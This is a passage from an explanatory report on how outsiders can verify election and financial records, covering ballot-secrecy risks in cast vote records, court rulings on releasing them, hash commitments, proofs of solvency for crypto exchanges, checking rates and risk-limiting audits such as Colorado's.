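Most of the 3,492 exposed voters had cast either a provisional ballot or a ballot with only federal contests, which exists because Arizona requires proof of citizenship for state elections but federal law bars it from requiring that proof for federal elections. These two types made up 0.6% of all ballots but 86% of the exposed ones. A provisional voter had a 27% chance of exposure, compared with 0.06% for someone who voted by mail. Among voters who cast neither type, ballot records would expose 496, or about one in 4,200.

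These counts assume that someone trying to identify voters has a complete list of who voted, but ordinary copies of the list have gaps. A commercial version for Maricopa was missing nearly 27,000 names. Kuriwaki and colleagues expect ballot records to expose a smaller share of voters in most other counties, because Maricopa has unusually many tiny groups. Primaries expose a larger share. In the county's 2022 primary, which had a third as many voters in the same number of precincts, a voter was two to five times as likely to be exposed.

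### Merging small groups, and adding noise

The simplest protection is to merge a small unanimous group with another group. Suppose Precinct 1 has three voters with a certain ballot style, who all chose Adams, and Precinct 2 has 40 with the same style, of whom 22 chose Adams and 18 chose Baker. The published file labels all 43 ballots "Precinct 1 or 2". Adams still has 25 votes and Baker 18, so the county total does not change, but nobody can check Precinct 1's result separately.

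*Cast vote records* uses this method. Without it, the database would have exposed up to 5,391 of its 166.7 million recorded choices. The researchers merged each exposed group with the smallest suitable group in the same county, to blur as few precinct labels as possible. Merging cannot hide what a county has already published in its own precinct tables, which the researchers say contain nearly all of the revealing information.

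Blanking out the votes is worse for checking and often protects no one. If a county hides the choices of three voters but publishes a total of 10,000 votes for Adams, and the visible ballots include 9,997 votes for him, then all three voted for Adams. Many Colorado counties hide choices in groups of fewer than ten. Florida, Nevada and New Mexico set thresholds between five and 30 votes for results by voting method, and Germany combines any precinct of fewer than 50 votes with another.

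A higher threshold protects more people but affects many who were never at risk. In Maricopa, treating every group of five or fewer would cut the number of exposed voters by 65%. Eliminating exposure would require a threshold of 31, which would also affect more than 11,000 voters whose choices were already safe, about half a percent of the county's ballots. If officials merge the groups, those ballots would lose some local detail, but every vote would still be counted. Kuriwaki and colleagues also suggest addressing the cause by reporting provisional ballots as ordinary in-person ones and putting the federal-only ballots into a single countywide group.

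North Carolina adds a random number to some of its detailed results, or subtracts one, and does not disclose how it chooses the numbers. Random noise is a good protection for many official statistics, because researchers who know how the noise works can still find the overall pattern. But an outsider checking a vote total needs the exact figures. If a precinct reports 214 votes for Adams and its ballots add up to 212, the outsider cannot tell whether the extra two are noise, a clerical error or fraud.

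The errors also grow as the outsider adds up more precincts. If each precinct's figure carries independent noise with a standard deviation of *s* votes, the sum over *n* precincts has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{n}$$

With two votes of noise in each of 2,500 precincts, the statewide sum would typically be off by about 100 votes. North Carolina's election board warns that the candidate who leads in the noisy results may not be the certified winner.

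There is a deeper conflict with differential privacy, the formal standard behind such methods. It limits how much the published answer can depend on any one person. Let *D* be the full set of voters and *D′* the same set without one of them. If *M* is the procedure that produces the published answer *m*, the standard requires

$$\frac{\Pr[M(D)=m]}{\Pr[M(D')=m]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

where a small *ε* means strong privacy. Now let Adams win by one vote. With everyone included, an accurate count names him the winner with probability 1. Without one of his supporters the race is a tie, and the probability that he is the outright winner is 0. The ratio is infinite, so no value of *ε* will do. Newer methods could keep the official totals exact and add noise only to the figures below them, but no election office has adopted one. Even then the sum would match while the precinct results were deliberately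 false, and a source check of any precinct would fail.

### A flood of requests

American jurisdictions disagree about whether to release ballot records. Los Angeles rented out tapes of its records in the 1980s. Alaska, Georgia and Maryland have published theirs, as have some counties, including Dane County, which offers them for a do-it-yourself audit. Since September 2023, Texas has made ballot images or cast vote records available to the public from the day after the final canvass. Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests. When O'Donnell's collaborators wrote to almost every county in the country, 23 states replied that they had no records they could provide under their laws.

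In some states the number of records requests rose four- or fivefold between 2020 and 2022. In August 2022 the businessman Mike Lindell, a prominent promoter of the claim that Trump had won, urged his followers to ask for cast vote records, and many offices received repeated, nearly identical requests.

Some of the people who obtained the files plotted each candidate's running share of the vote in the order of the records. The curves were smooth, and activists took this as evidence that an algorithm had controlled the count. But any running share becomes smooth as the count grows. If Adams has 60% of the first 100,000 ballots, the next hundred can move his share by less than a tenth of a percentage point even if all of them go to Baker. A running share can also slide for a long time if the file groups ballots by how they were cast. Suppose the file begins with 100,000 mail ballots, 60% of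 them for Adams, followed by 50,000 ballots from polling places, 40% of them for Adams. His share will drift down from 60% to 53.3% without any tampering.

Incomplete files can lead to a similar mistake. Someone who added up the posted Cuyahoga file without knowing that it lacked the mailed votes would find far more votes in the official result than in the records. Mail voters favoured Biden in 2020, so it would look as if someone had added the extra votes for him. Hinkle and colleagues warn that people may misrepresent such data, deliberately or not, because reading it correctly takes technical skill and knowledge of local procedures. They also note that an office that withholds its records risks accusations of secrecy and fraud.

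Researchers can use the same data to test suspicions that they can't test with precinct totals. One common argument in 2020 was that Trump could not really have lost in places where other Republicans won. Testing it requires knowing whether individual voters chose Biden for president and Republicans for other offices. In the battleground states in *Cast vote records*, 1.9% of voters who otherwise supported Republicans for Congress and the state legislature chose Biden, while 1.2% of those who otherwise supported Democrats chose Trump. After the 2000 election, researchers used ballot records with other data to show that a confusing ballot design in Palm Beach County, Florida, had deprived Al Gore of enough votes to change the winner of the presidency.

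Publication is probably justified where officials can protect small groups of voters. The people who misread the curves had already decided to look for fraud, and refusing to publish would have given them another grievance and left everyone else unable to check their claims. Offices can prevent some mistakes by stating next to each file which ballots it lacks and why. Dodge County, Wisconsin, for example, explains on its website that its records are unofficial election-night data and that the final result also includes provisional ballots and small corrections. However, there is little evidence that publication increases public trust. The U.S. experiment that Kuriwaki and colleagues cite tested the publication of audit results, and they did not try to measure the value of publishing ballots.

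### Courts, legislatures and a flaw in Georgia

In April 2026 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court unanimously ordered Lycoming County to release its cast vote records from the 2020 election. The county had argued that the records were the contents of ballot boxes and voting machines, which state law keeps closed. According to WPSU's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruling on cast vote records creates uncertainty for counties* (2026), the justices called the records "spreadsheets of raw data pulled from the cast ballots" and said that releasing them would let the public check the county's arithmetic. The activist Heather Honey had requested them in October 2021, four and a half years earlier, so the ruling came too late for anyone to use the records to challenge the result, though they are still useful to historians.

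The court relied on the fact that Lycoming's equipment shuffles the records, so their order in the file doesn't reveal the order in which people voted. According to Legal Newsline's *Pa. justices order release of Lycoming Co. election data*, the court accepted that a lone voter or a unanimous group would still lose secrecy. It left other counties to later cases, and only seven of them use the same manufacturer's machines. An official in Columbia County asked how the records of Centralia, which has four voters, could be shuffled.

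Around the same time, a Michigan judge considered the other record involved, the voter list. The state had stopped disclosing whether each person voted by mail, early or on election day, because that detail could help someone narrow down who cast which ballot in a small precinct. According to WVPE's *Judge* (2026), the judge ruled that a risk to very few voters could not justify withholding the information statewide, and he ordered a hearing to look for a compromise. His reasoning fits the Maricopa numbers, where the risk is concentrated in groups that officials can identify in advance and merge.

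South Dakota's governor signed a law in March providing for the publication of ballot images and cast vote records (BillSponsor, *South Dakota Senate Bill 114*, 2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a bill that would have made cast vote records public. According to the Arizona Legislature's text, the bill would have hidden the choices in any precinct, part of a precinct or ballot style with fewer than 25 registered voters. This threshold would have missed much of the problem in Maricopa, because a precinct with hundreds of registered voters can have just three provisional ballots. The bill would also have barred officials from randomising the files, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1038*. Its supporters may have wanted to stop officials from altering evidence, but in Pennsylvania randomising was the safeguard that made release acceptable.

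Some of Georgia's scanners give each record a number that is supposed to hide the order of the ballots, but a flaw called DVSorder, which researchers made public in 2022, lets people recover that order. Anyone who knows the order in which people voted, for example from watching the queue, can then match names to ballots. Brumback reported in September 2026, in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, that security advocates were urging the state to fix the flaw.

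The Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026) reports that Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, used widely available AI tools to recover the scanning order of about 1.5 million ballots from the May primary. In tests in two counties, it reports, he could link most voters to their ballots. The Coalition is an advocacy group with a stake in the lawsuit, so its account needs independent confirmation. If it is right, the exposure in those counties is hundreds of times greater than the 0.17% in Maricopa. Kuriwaki and colleagues deliberately left ballot order out of their estimate, reasoning that officials could solve that problem separately.

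In November the group's leader and two other plaintiffs asked a court to stop VotingWorks, an organisation that helps Georgia audit its paper ballots, from accepting traceable files. The dispute is therefore not only about publication, since officials and their contractors can also misuse a file that the public never sees. Outsiders could still recompute the totals if the records were properly shuffled, but it would be harder to compare a record with its paper ballot, because an auditor needs some way to find that ballot.

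## How outsiders can tell that no record is missing or invented

Ballot records can add up correctly even when the file lacks every mailed vote, as the one posted for Cuyahoga County apparently did.

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients and 500 of them recover. It publishes 600 true records, including all 500 recoveries, and reports a success rate of 83%. Anyone who recalculates the rate from these records also gets 83%. By choosing other records, the clinic could have reported any rate from 0% to 100%. An AI developer could do the same by publishing only some of its test runs. But if outsiders know that the clinic treated 1,000 patients, they can work out that the true rate is between 50% and 90%, since the missing 400 may all have stayed ill or all have recovered.

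### Lists and counts kept by someone else

The clinic's manifest would be a list of all 1,000 patients, fixed before anyone knew who would recover.

An early list alone does not protect against invented units, because an official who lists a non-existent polling station in June can submit a result for it in August. Parties and observers therefore need the list early enough to visit the addresses.

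A control total is a separate count, ideally kept by someone else, that the records have to match. Suppose a polling station with 600 registered voters receives 500 blank ballots. At the end of the day, the ballots counted, spoiled and unused must add up to 500. The ballots counted must also equal the number of names that officials crossed off the voters' list. Here are an honest count and three ways of adding 30 false ballots:

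| What happened | Counted | Spoiled | Unused | Sum | Names crossed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest count | 408 | 12 | 80 | 500 | 408 |
| Ballots printed elsewhere | 438 | 12 | 80 | 530 | 408 |
| Ballots taken from the unused stack | 438 | 12 | 50 | 500 | 408 |
| The same, with 30 absent voters' names crossed off | 438 | 12 | 50 | 500 | 438 |

The ballot count exposes the first fraud and the voters' list exposes the second. The third passes both tests, as well as the crudest one, that votes can't exceed registered voters, which would allow 192 invented votes at this station. Someone could detect the third fraud only by asking the absent voters whether they had voted, or by having counted people at the door. These totals also can't reveal votes moved from one candidate to another, as in the falsified record from Station 5.

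Serial numbers can show whether a record is missing. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) proposes a system in which each voter draws a random number from a mechanical device like a lottery machine. The authority later publishes every number next to the voter's chosen candidate, in lists of around 5,000 votes. Each list is grouped by candidate and numbered from 1 without gaps. If Baker's votes run from line 2,311 to line 5,000, Baker has 2,690 votes on that list, minus a few dummy votes that officials cast before the polls opened. A citizen can check this on paper without software.

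Because the authority assigns the line numbers after the vote, anyone can delete a vote before the numbering without leaving a gap. Only the voter would notice, and only if they looked for their random number. Numbers printed in advance, as in a book of receipts, give better protection because a missing receipt leaves a gap in the sequence. But an election can't number its ballots and record who got which, since that would end the secrecy of the vote.

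A rigged voting machine could give two voters who chose the same candidate the same random number and publish one line for both. Both voters would find their vote, and the machine could add a false one without changing the total number of votes. But the machine has to guess how the second voter will vote, and a wrong guess puts the same number next to two candidates. Gat estimates that a machine that guessed right nine times in ten could steal about 180 votes before it produced 20 of these visible repeats.

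### Fixing the records in advance

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file, however long, into a short string of letters and digits called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice find a second file with the same hash. An organisation can therefore publish the hash of its records on Monday, as a commitment, and the records themselves on Friday. Anyone can then run the records through the function and check whether they have changed since Monday.

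If an organisation published only the hash of a short record, such as a bank balance, an outsider could discover the record by hashing every plausible value until one matched. To prevent this, the organisation attaches a long random number to the record before hashing it and gives that number only to the person entitled to check the record.

The publisher has to commit to its records before anyone knows which ones people will inspect. *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022), an analysis by the investment firm Jump Crypto, describes how a cryptocurrency exchange (a company that holds digital coins for its customers) could delay its replies to customers and so steal almost every deposit while still passing every check. The exchange takes some customers' coins and leaves their balances out of its records. When customers ask for proof that their balances are included, it takes 24 hours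 to reply. In that time it restores the balances of those who asked, removes other people's and produces a new file.

A commitment proves only that the file has not changed. If Ben's balance was missing on Monday, it will be missing on Friday too.

### A sum tree for four customers

Exchanges use commitments to show how much they owe. Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, collapsed after losing more than $450 million of its customers' assets. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2011 the exchange had tried to reassure sceptics by moving over 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction. The transfer showed that Mt. Gox held a lot of bitcoins, but not how much it owed.

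Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way to commit to the debts with a Merkle sum tree. Suppose that an exchange has four customers:

| Level | Amounts in bitcoins |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Ana 5, Ben 3, Carla 8, Dev 4 |
| Pairs | Ana and Ben 8, Carla and Dev 12 |
| Root | 20 |

Each entry consists of an amount and a hash. For an account, the exchange hashes the balance together with the customer's ID and a random number. For a pair, it adds the two balances and hashes the sum together with the two account hashes. It combines the two pairs in the same way to get the root, which it publishes. Carla can then check that her 8 bitcoins are part of the 20:

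1. She hashes her balance, her ID and the random number that the exchange has sent her.
2. The exchange sends her Dev's amount and hash, without his name. She adds 8 and 4 to get 12, and works out the pair's hash.
3. The exchange sends her the amount and hash for the other pair. She adds 12 and 8 to get 20, and works out the root's hash.
4. She compares her total and her hash with the published root.

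With a million customers, Carla would need only about 20 entries from the exchange, since each step up the tree doubles the number of accounts covered. But she learns that some customer has exactly 4 bitcoins, a leak that later designs prevent. All the customers have to compare their results with the same public root, or the exchange could show each of them a different tree.

If the exchange replaces Ben's 3 with a zero, the root falls to 17. Ana, Carla and Dev still find their own balances, and their sums still match the root, so Ben is the only customer who can find the error.

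Hu, Zhang and Guo (2018), in *Breaking the Binding*, showed that Maxwell's original tree is not secure even when customers check. A pair's hash covers the sum of the two balances but not each balance, so the exchange can publish 5 for Ana and Ben instead of 8. It tells Ana that her neighbour has 0 and tells Ben that his neighbour has 2. Both get a sum of 5 and the same hash. By doing the same for the other pair and at the root, the exchange could reduce its published debt from 20 to 8, the largest single balance, and all four customers' checks would succeed. Hashing the two amounts separately prevents this because it forces the exchange to choose one figure for each customer.

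An exchange could also invent a customer with a balance of minus 10 to reduce its reported debts. Dagher and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic proof that no balance is negative. An exchange has no reason to invent customers with positive balances, because they would increase its reported debts. In an election, however, invented votes help the cheat, and no real voter will look for them. Voters who look up their own ballots can therefore find missing votes, but someone still has to compare the total with the number of people who voted to detect invented ones.

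### What exchanges publish now

More exchanges adopted these proofs after FTX, another large exchange, collapsed in 2022. Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022), in *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, found that several high-profile exchanges had already implemented their proofs incorrectly. Some cut hashes to 8 bytes, so a computer needs only a few billion attempts to find two records with the same hash. Some did not guarantee that each customer had a unique ID. If two customers have the same ID and the same balance, an exchange can show both of them one record and count the debt once. Chalkias and colleagues describe these flaws as exploitable, but that is not evidence that an exchange exploited them.

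*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) reports that Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io all offer such proofs. Binance commits to its customers' balances in a hash tree that contains no sums. It then adds a short cryptographic proof that the balances add up to the stated total. An auditor can verify this proof without seeing any of the balances. A 32-core machine reportedly takes about a minute to produce the proof for 700 customers. The other three exchanges use variations of this method. Customers still have to check that the exchange used the right balance for them.

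*LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing an exchange's debts to its customers in a form that anyone can add up. The exchange splits each balance into standard amounts, so a customer with 3.12 bitcoins becomes six anonymous lines: three of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01. No amount can be negative. For ten million customers, the file would be about 5 gigabytes, and an outsider with an ordinary connection could download and check it in under ten minutes.

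Even a complete and correct list of customers' balances leaves out the exchange's other debts. Suppose the exchange with four customers holds 22 bitcoins but also owes a bank 10. It can pay its customers in full only if the bank waits, yet its proof would show that it holds more than it owes them. According to Jump Crypto, such a proof also omits unpaid salaries and assets pledged as collateral.

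The assets may not belong to the exchange either. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* points out that outsiders cannot determine solvency without knowing which crypto addresses a firm controls. But a firm can control coins it doesn't own. Dagher and colleagues explain that an exchange can show it has the key to coins that a friend has lent it for the day, and that two exchanges can use the same coins in turn. They offer an extension that reveals such sharing if all exchanges publish their proofs for the same moment. Exchanges have typically left long gaps between proofs, such as a month, which gives a dishonest exchange plenty of time to arrange a loan.

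Customers can also help the exchange cheat. Mohamed and Karame describe a deal in which Alice agrees not to check her balance. The exchange records it as zero and promises to let her withdraw her money before anyone else. If she later has doubts, she can run the check and complain as though she were a victim. They propose requiring a customer's digital signature for every change to a balance. Alice would then have to sign a withdrawal and could no longer deny her part in the deal.

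In the system that Dagher and colleagues propose, an honest customer who finds a mistake cannot prove what the balance should have been, and the exchange cannot prove that a complaint is false. Gat tries to solve this problem for voters with receipts on hard-to-forge paper, which they can show to an election tribunal.

### How many people have to check

Most customers and voters will never check their records, but not everybody has to. Suppose that each person checks with probability *p* and that someone has altered *k* records. The chance that the first affected person does not check is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them do is

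$$P(\text{no altered record is checked})=(1-p)^k$$

At a checking rate of 1%, Jump Crypto calculates, an exchange that alters 69 accounts has an even chance of escaping. The following table gives the number of altered records at which the chance of detection reaches 95%:

| Share who check | Altered records |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 13.4% | 21 |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. If 1% of people check, the chance of detecting at least one of 299 altered records is the same in a file of ten thousand as in one of ten million. This makes checking more effective in large elections, where a cheat usually has to change many votes to alter the result.

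Kim and colleagues use the formula to argue for simpler checks. If an exchange leaves out 100 customers, the chance of detection is 9.5% when one customer in a thousand checks and 99.4% when one in twenty does. But they assumed both checking rates and did not measure how many people would use their system.

In the November 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia, some voters used vVote, an electronic system described in *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2018). The system took 1,121 votes, 973 of them in London and the rest at 24 centres in Victoria, mainly from people who were blind or had other difficulties with paper ballots.

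Each voter received a printed list of the candidates in random order and ranked them on a tablet. The tablet printed the rankings on a separate receipt, in the same order but without the names. The voter compared the two sheets, destroyed the list of names and took the receipt home. Nobody could tell from the receipt alone whom the voter had chosen. The voter could later look up the receipt on a public website and check whether the rankings matched.

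Voters looked up about 150 receipts, or 13.4% of the votes. The closest race, in the district of Prahran, had a margin of 41 votes, so a cheat would have had to move at least 21 from one candidate to the other. The chance that nobody looked up any of those 21 would have been

$$(1-0.134)^{21}=0.866^{21}\approx 0.049$$

A fraud large enough to change the result would therefore have had about a 95% chance of being discovered, and no voter complained of a missing or altered vote. The average district had only about 13 electronic votes, so most districts had too few to reverse even a margin that small.

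The 95% figure generously assumes that 150 lookups came from 150 different voters who each read the page carefully. If 100 voters made all the lookups, the figure falls to 86%. It also covers only changes made after the machine printed the receipt. If the printed order of the candidates had differed from the order stored in the system, the rankings would have gone to the wrong candidates even though every receipt matched the website. To guard against this, the system committed to the order in advance, and voters could demand a test of their candidate list before using it. But officials feared that the test would confuse people and did not tell voters about it.

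Surveys do not reliably predict how many people will check their receipts. About 40% of the London voters who answered a survey said they were likely to look up their receipts, roughly three times the share of all vVote users who did. More than half of the respondents wrongly believed that the receipt revealed their vote. The survey did not find that people who distrusted electronic voting were more likely to use the checks.

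### A cheat who can guess who checks

The formula assumes that each person's decision to check is independent of other people's decisions and of which records the cheat alters. If all 150 lookups in the Victorian election had come from London, someone could have altered any of the 148 votes cast in Victoria with no risk of discovery. In Prahran, a cheat who could pick votes whose owners were only a tenth as likely to check would have cut the chance of discovery from 95% to about 25%.

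Exchanges are well placed to make such guesses, because customers usually start the check on the exchange's own website, where the company can see who has opened the page and who hasn't looked at it in years. Jump Crypto models an exchange where 1% of customers check. If the exchange picks accounts at random, it can alter 10 with a 90% chance of going undetected. With the same chance, it can alter 1,054 if it can find customers who are a hundred times less likely to check, and 411,795 if it can also dismiss the first 49 complaints as mistakes. Jump Crypto does not claim that these assumptions are realistic, but dismissing complaints may be easy when many of them come from customers who have forgotten a recent trade.

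Exchanges could send every customer the proof automatically, and would then learn less about who reads it. A browser extension could run the check in the background for people who would never do it themselves.

Gat argues that an attacker in a large election would run out of votes that are safe to switch, but his example assumes about twice as many switches as the attacker needs. In the example, Candidate A has 5.1 million votes and Candidate B has 4.9 million. The attacker knows of 100,000 votes for A whose owners will not check, but switches 200,000 and chooses the rest blindly. With 1,000 careful voters checking, at least ten would almost certainly find their votes changed. However, switching just 100,001 votes would give B a majority of two, and the attacker would have to choose only one of those votes blindly. The 1,000 checkers would almost certainly miss it. Gat's plan also requires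 officials to count a random sample of the paper ballot boxes, and knowing which voters never check their receipts would not help the attacker evade that count.

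## Testing published records against the originals

The false record from Station 5 added up correctly and appeared in its proper place on the list of stations. Someone had to open the box and count 420 ballots to find the 30 votes that had moved from Baker to Adams. Few authorities have the resources to count every box twice, so auditors usually open only some. If they choose the boxes at random after the records are final, a cheat can't predict which records are safe to falsify.

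### How many records to draw

Suppose that 1% of the records in a file are false. One randomly drawn record is genuine with probability 0.99, and *n* independent draws all turn up genuine records with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

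The auditors therefore need 299 draws, however large the file. The same formula applies when customers check their own balances, but there it assumes that customers decide whether to check independently of each other and of the cheat. Drawing records at random ensures that the auditors' selections are independent in both ways.

The formula allows auditors to draw the same record twice. If they set each record aside after drawing it, they need slightly fewer draws, about 258 in a file of 1,000 records with ten false ones.

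A clean sample can still miss false records. If one record in a thousand is false, a random sample of 299 has only a 26% chance of including a false one. Whether the missed records matter depends on how many false records it would take to change the result.

In Kenya's 2022 election, the shift that Odinga's lawyers alleged would have had to occur at about 1,700 polling stations, or 3.7% of the total, to erase Ruto's lead. A recount of 80 randomly drawn stations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one affected station. The court's officials recounted 47 stations that the petitioners had named, but they could have tested the whole country with much the same work by drawing stations at random.

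### Auditing the winner

A risk-limiting audit matches the amount of checking to the margin of victory. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the idea in 2008. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) defines the risk limit as the largest probability that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, where "outcome" means who won, not the exact number of votes. With a 5% risk limit, if the announced winner is wrong for any reason, including an attack by someone who knows how the audit works, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result. This does not mean that the announced winner has a 5% chance of being wrong.

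The most efficient common form compares single ballots with their cast vote records:

1. Officials commit to the cast vote records and to a manifest showing where each paper ballot is.
2. They check that the records produce the announced winner and that there are no more records than ballots, using a ballot count that does not come from the voting system. If the records produce a different winner, Mohanty and colleagues say, the audit should stop there because something is seriously wrong.
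3. They generate a random number in public, and software uses it to choose the ballots.
4. Auditors fetch each chosen ballot, read it by eye and compare it with its record.
5. They calculate how likely such a good match would be if the announced winner had really lost. If that probability is at or below the risk limit, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand and the hand count replaces the reported result.

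The sample size follows from the 1% example. Let *N* be the number of ballots and *V* the winner's lead in votes, so the margin is *μ* = *V*/*N*. A wrong record can inflate the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the record shows a vote for the winner and the paper shows one for the runner-up. If the announced winner actually lost or tied, the errors must have inflated the lead by at least *V* votes, so at least *V*/2 of the records are wrong. With a 2% margin, that is 1% of the records, and 299 matching ballots would be enough to confirm the winner at a 5% risk limit.

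In practice, auditors draw slightly more. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, derives the usual formula, following the method that Stark (2010), in *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*, proposed. If every ballot matches its record, a risk limit of *α* requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln\left(1-\frac{\mu}{2\gamma}\right)}$$

The constant *γ* is a safety factor, which *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* sets at 1.03905. With *μ* = 0.02 and *α* = 0.05, the fraction is −2.9957/−0.009671, or 309.8, so the auditors need 310 ballots.

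The 11 extra ballots are a kind of insurance. Without the safety factor, a single record that shows the winner where the paper shows the runner-up would force a full hand count, even if an auditor had only pulled the wrong sheet from the stack. With it, the calculation can absorb such an error at the price of a larger sample. If the sample contains *o*₁ records that inflate the lead by one vote and *o*₂ that inflate it by two, the auditors may stop once

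$$\frac{\bigl(1-\mu/(2\gamma)\bigr)^n}{\bigl(1-1/(2\gamma)\bigr)^{o_1}\,\bigl(1-1/\gamma\bigr)^{o_2}}\le\alpha$$

Errors in the other direction, which understate the lead, reduce the left-hand side and let the audit finish sooner. At a 5% risk limit, these are the ballots required:

| Margin | No errors | One 1-vote error | One 2-vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 75 | 128 |
| 2% | 310 | 378 | 650 |
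| 1% | 622 | 758 | 1,302 |
| 0.1% | 6,224 | 7,588 | 13,041 |

The number of ballots cast does not appear in the table, so a state with four million voters needs no more checking than a county with forty thousand if the percentage margin is the same. Halving the margin roughly doubles the number of ballots auditors must check. Where machines keep no record of individual ballots, auditors can instead sample paper ballots and check whether the announced winner is ahead in the sample, but halving the margin then roughly quadruples the number they must check.

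The calculation assumes that the paper is complete and that nobody has swapped it. Mohanty and colleagues call a risk-limiting audit of unreliable paper "security theater" and want officials to check the seals, logs and ballot counts beforehand.

The number of records also has to be right. If auditors draw from the list of records, they can never draw a ballot that has no record. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) explains that such an audit keeps its guarantee only if there are at least as many records as ballots. Officials who aren't sure how many ballots they have can add blank rows to the list, but the blanks can make the sample much larger. Under standard settings, the audit can finish only if the possible shortfall is less than a fifth of the margin, which is 0.4% of the ballots in a race with a 2% margin.

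### Why the records come before the draw

Officials must finalize the records before auditors draw their sample of ballots. Suppose a county has falsified 5,000 records and learns which 310 ballots the auditors will inspect. If it can still edit the file, it only has to correct the false records among those 310, and every inspected ballot will match its record. The random number used to draw the sample must also stay unknown until the records are final. Otherwise, a cheat could work out which ballots will be chosen and falsify only the other records.

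The most open way to commit to the records before an audit is to publish them all. Anyone can then add them up beforehand and watch the auditors test them. But publishing complete ballot records endangers secrecy, because a vote buyer can recognise a seller's ballot by an agreed pattern of choices. Benaloh and colleagues give the example of a sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests. A voter can fill in every contest in more than 589,000 different ways, and leaving some blank raises the number to over 688 million.

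Benaloh and colleagues propose publishing a separate list of votes for each contest, so that the lists don't show any voter's choices side by side. Officials keep secret which entries belong to which ballot, but commit to the links in advance. When the auditors draw a ballot, the officials reveal the links for that ballot alone. Observers can still add up every contest, and they see only a few hundred complete ballots. If the audit leads to a full hand count, observers may see every ballot, which Benaloh and colleagues accept in order to correct a wrong result.

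A simpler method is to publish only a hash of the whole file. This proves that the county did not edit the file after the draw, but outsiders cannot use a hash to check the totals. If they later obtain a copy in which officials have hidden some choices to protect small groups of voters, its hash will differ from the published one, and they cannot tell whether privacy was the only reason for the change. A separate commitment for each record would let them verify every record the county had not changed.

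### Colorado's audits, and larger units elsewhere

Colorado has run risk-limiting audits since 2017. Boulder County's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025) reports that 63 of the state's 64 counties take part, and the other, San Juan, counts its ballots by hand. According to Verified Voting, an American election-security group, state law requires the audit to finish before the results become final, and the audit continues until it meets the risk limit or leads to a full hand count. Colorado's audits can therefore correct a wrong outcome. Benaloh and colleagues found in 2011 that most American audit laws did not provide for this.

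For the November 2025 election, Colorado set a risk limit of 3%. In a race with a 2% margin, auditors would need to check 363 ballots if none showed an error. At a public meeting, officials used 20 dice rolls to produce a random number, 54023377576816319259, which the state printed in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The selection software is open-source, so anyone with the number and the manifests can work out which ballots the auditors should have pulled. The Colorado Secretary of State also published every county's manifest, the hashes of the uploaded files, a video of the meeting and a comparison of each manifest with the county's ballot records.

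In *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025), the state announced on 20 November that the audit had confirmed an accurate count. This claim goes slightly beyond what such an audit can establish. The risk limit applies to the contests the state selected for auditing, and the audit tests who won them, not whether every vote total was exact.

The state also audited its 2026 primary and again reported that the results were accurate. According to its announcement, reproduced in the local magazine Yellow Scene (2026), no audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy caused by the voting system not working as intended. This is the state's own account, and it does not rule out discrepancies with other causes, such as an auditor misreading a ballot. It is still good evidence that the scanners work, but weaker evidence of how the procedure would handle a wrong reported winner.

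Georgia's audits compare whole batches of ballots, so auditors must count every ballot in each batch they draw. In 2025, they counted 328 batches from a Republican primary for the Public Service Commission and confirmed the outcome at a 5% risk limit, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2025 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025). Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's much larger 2022 audit went through more than 231,000 ballot cards. He calculates that about 1,300 would have been enough with ONEAudit, his newer method, which lets auditors draw single ballots even where machines report only batch totals.

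India's voting machines keep no record of individual ballots, but they can print a paper slip for each vote. Before the 2019 election, the country's election commission decided to count the slips from 5% of the polling booths in each state assembly district and compare them with the machines' totals. Mohanty and colleagues consider this too weak. Suppose that a district has 200 booths and that false results at ten of them are enough to change the winner. A random 5% sample, which is ten booths, would miss all ten false ones 59% of the time. In a landslide, checking ten booths may be more than necessary. A fixed percentage does not adjust for the margin of victory, and the check may not correct a wrong result unless a mismatch leads to further counting.

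One suggestion is to sort the slips into bundles by candidate and label each bundle with the candidate's name and the number of slips. The labels then act as a record for every slip, and auditors can test the labels by drawing single slips. Denmark already sorts its paper ballots this way, and researchers have used the bundles for a risk-limiting audit there.

### Observers at a sample of stations

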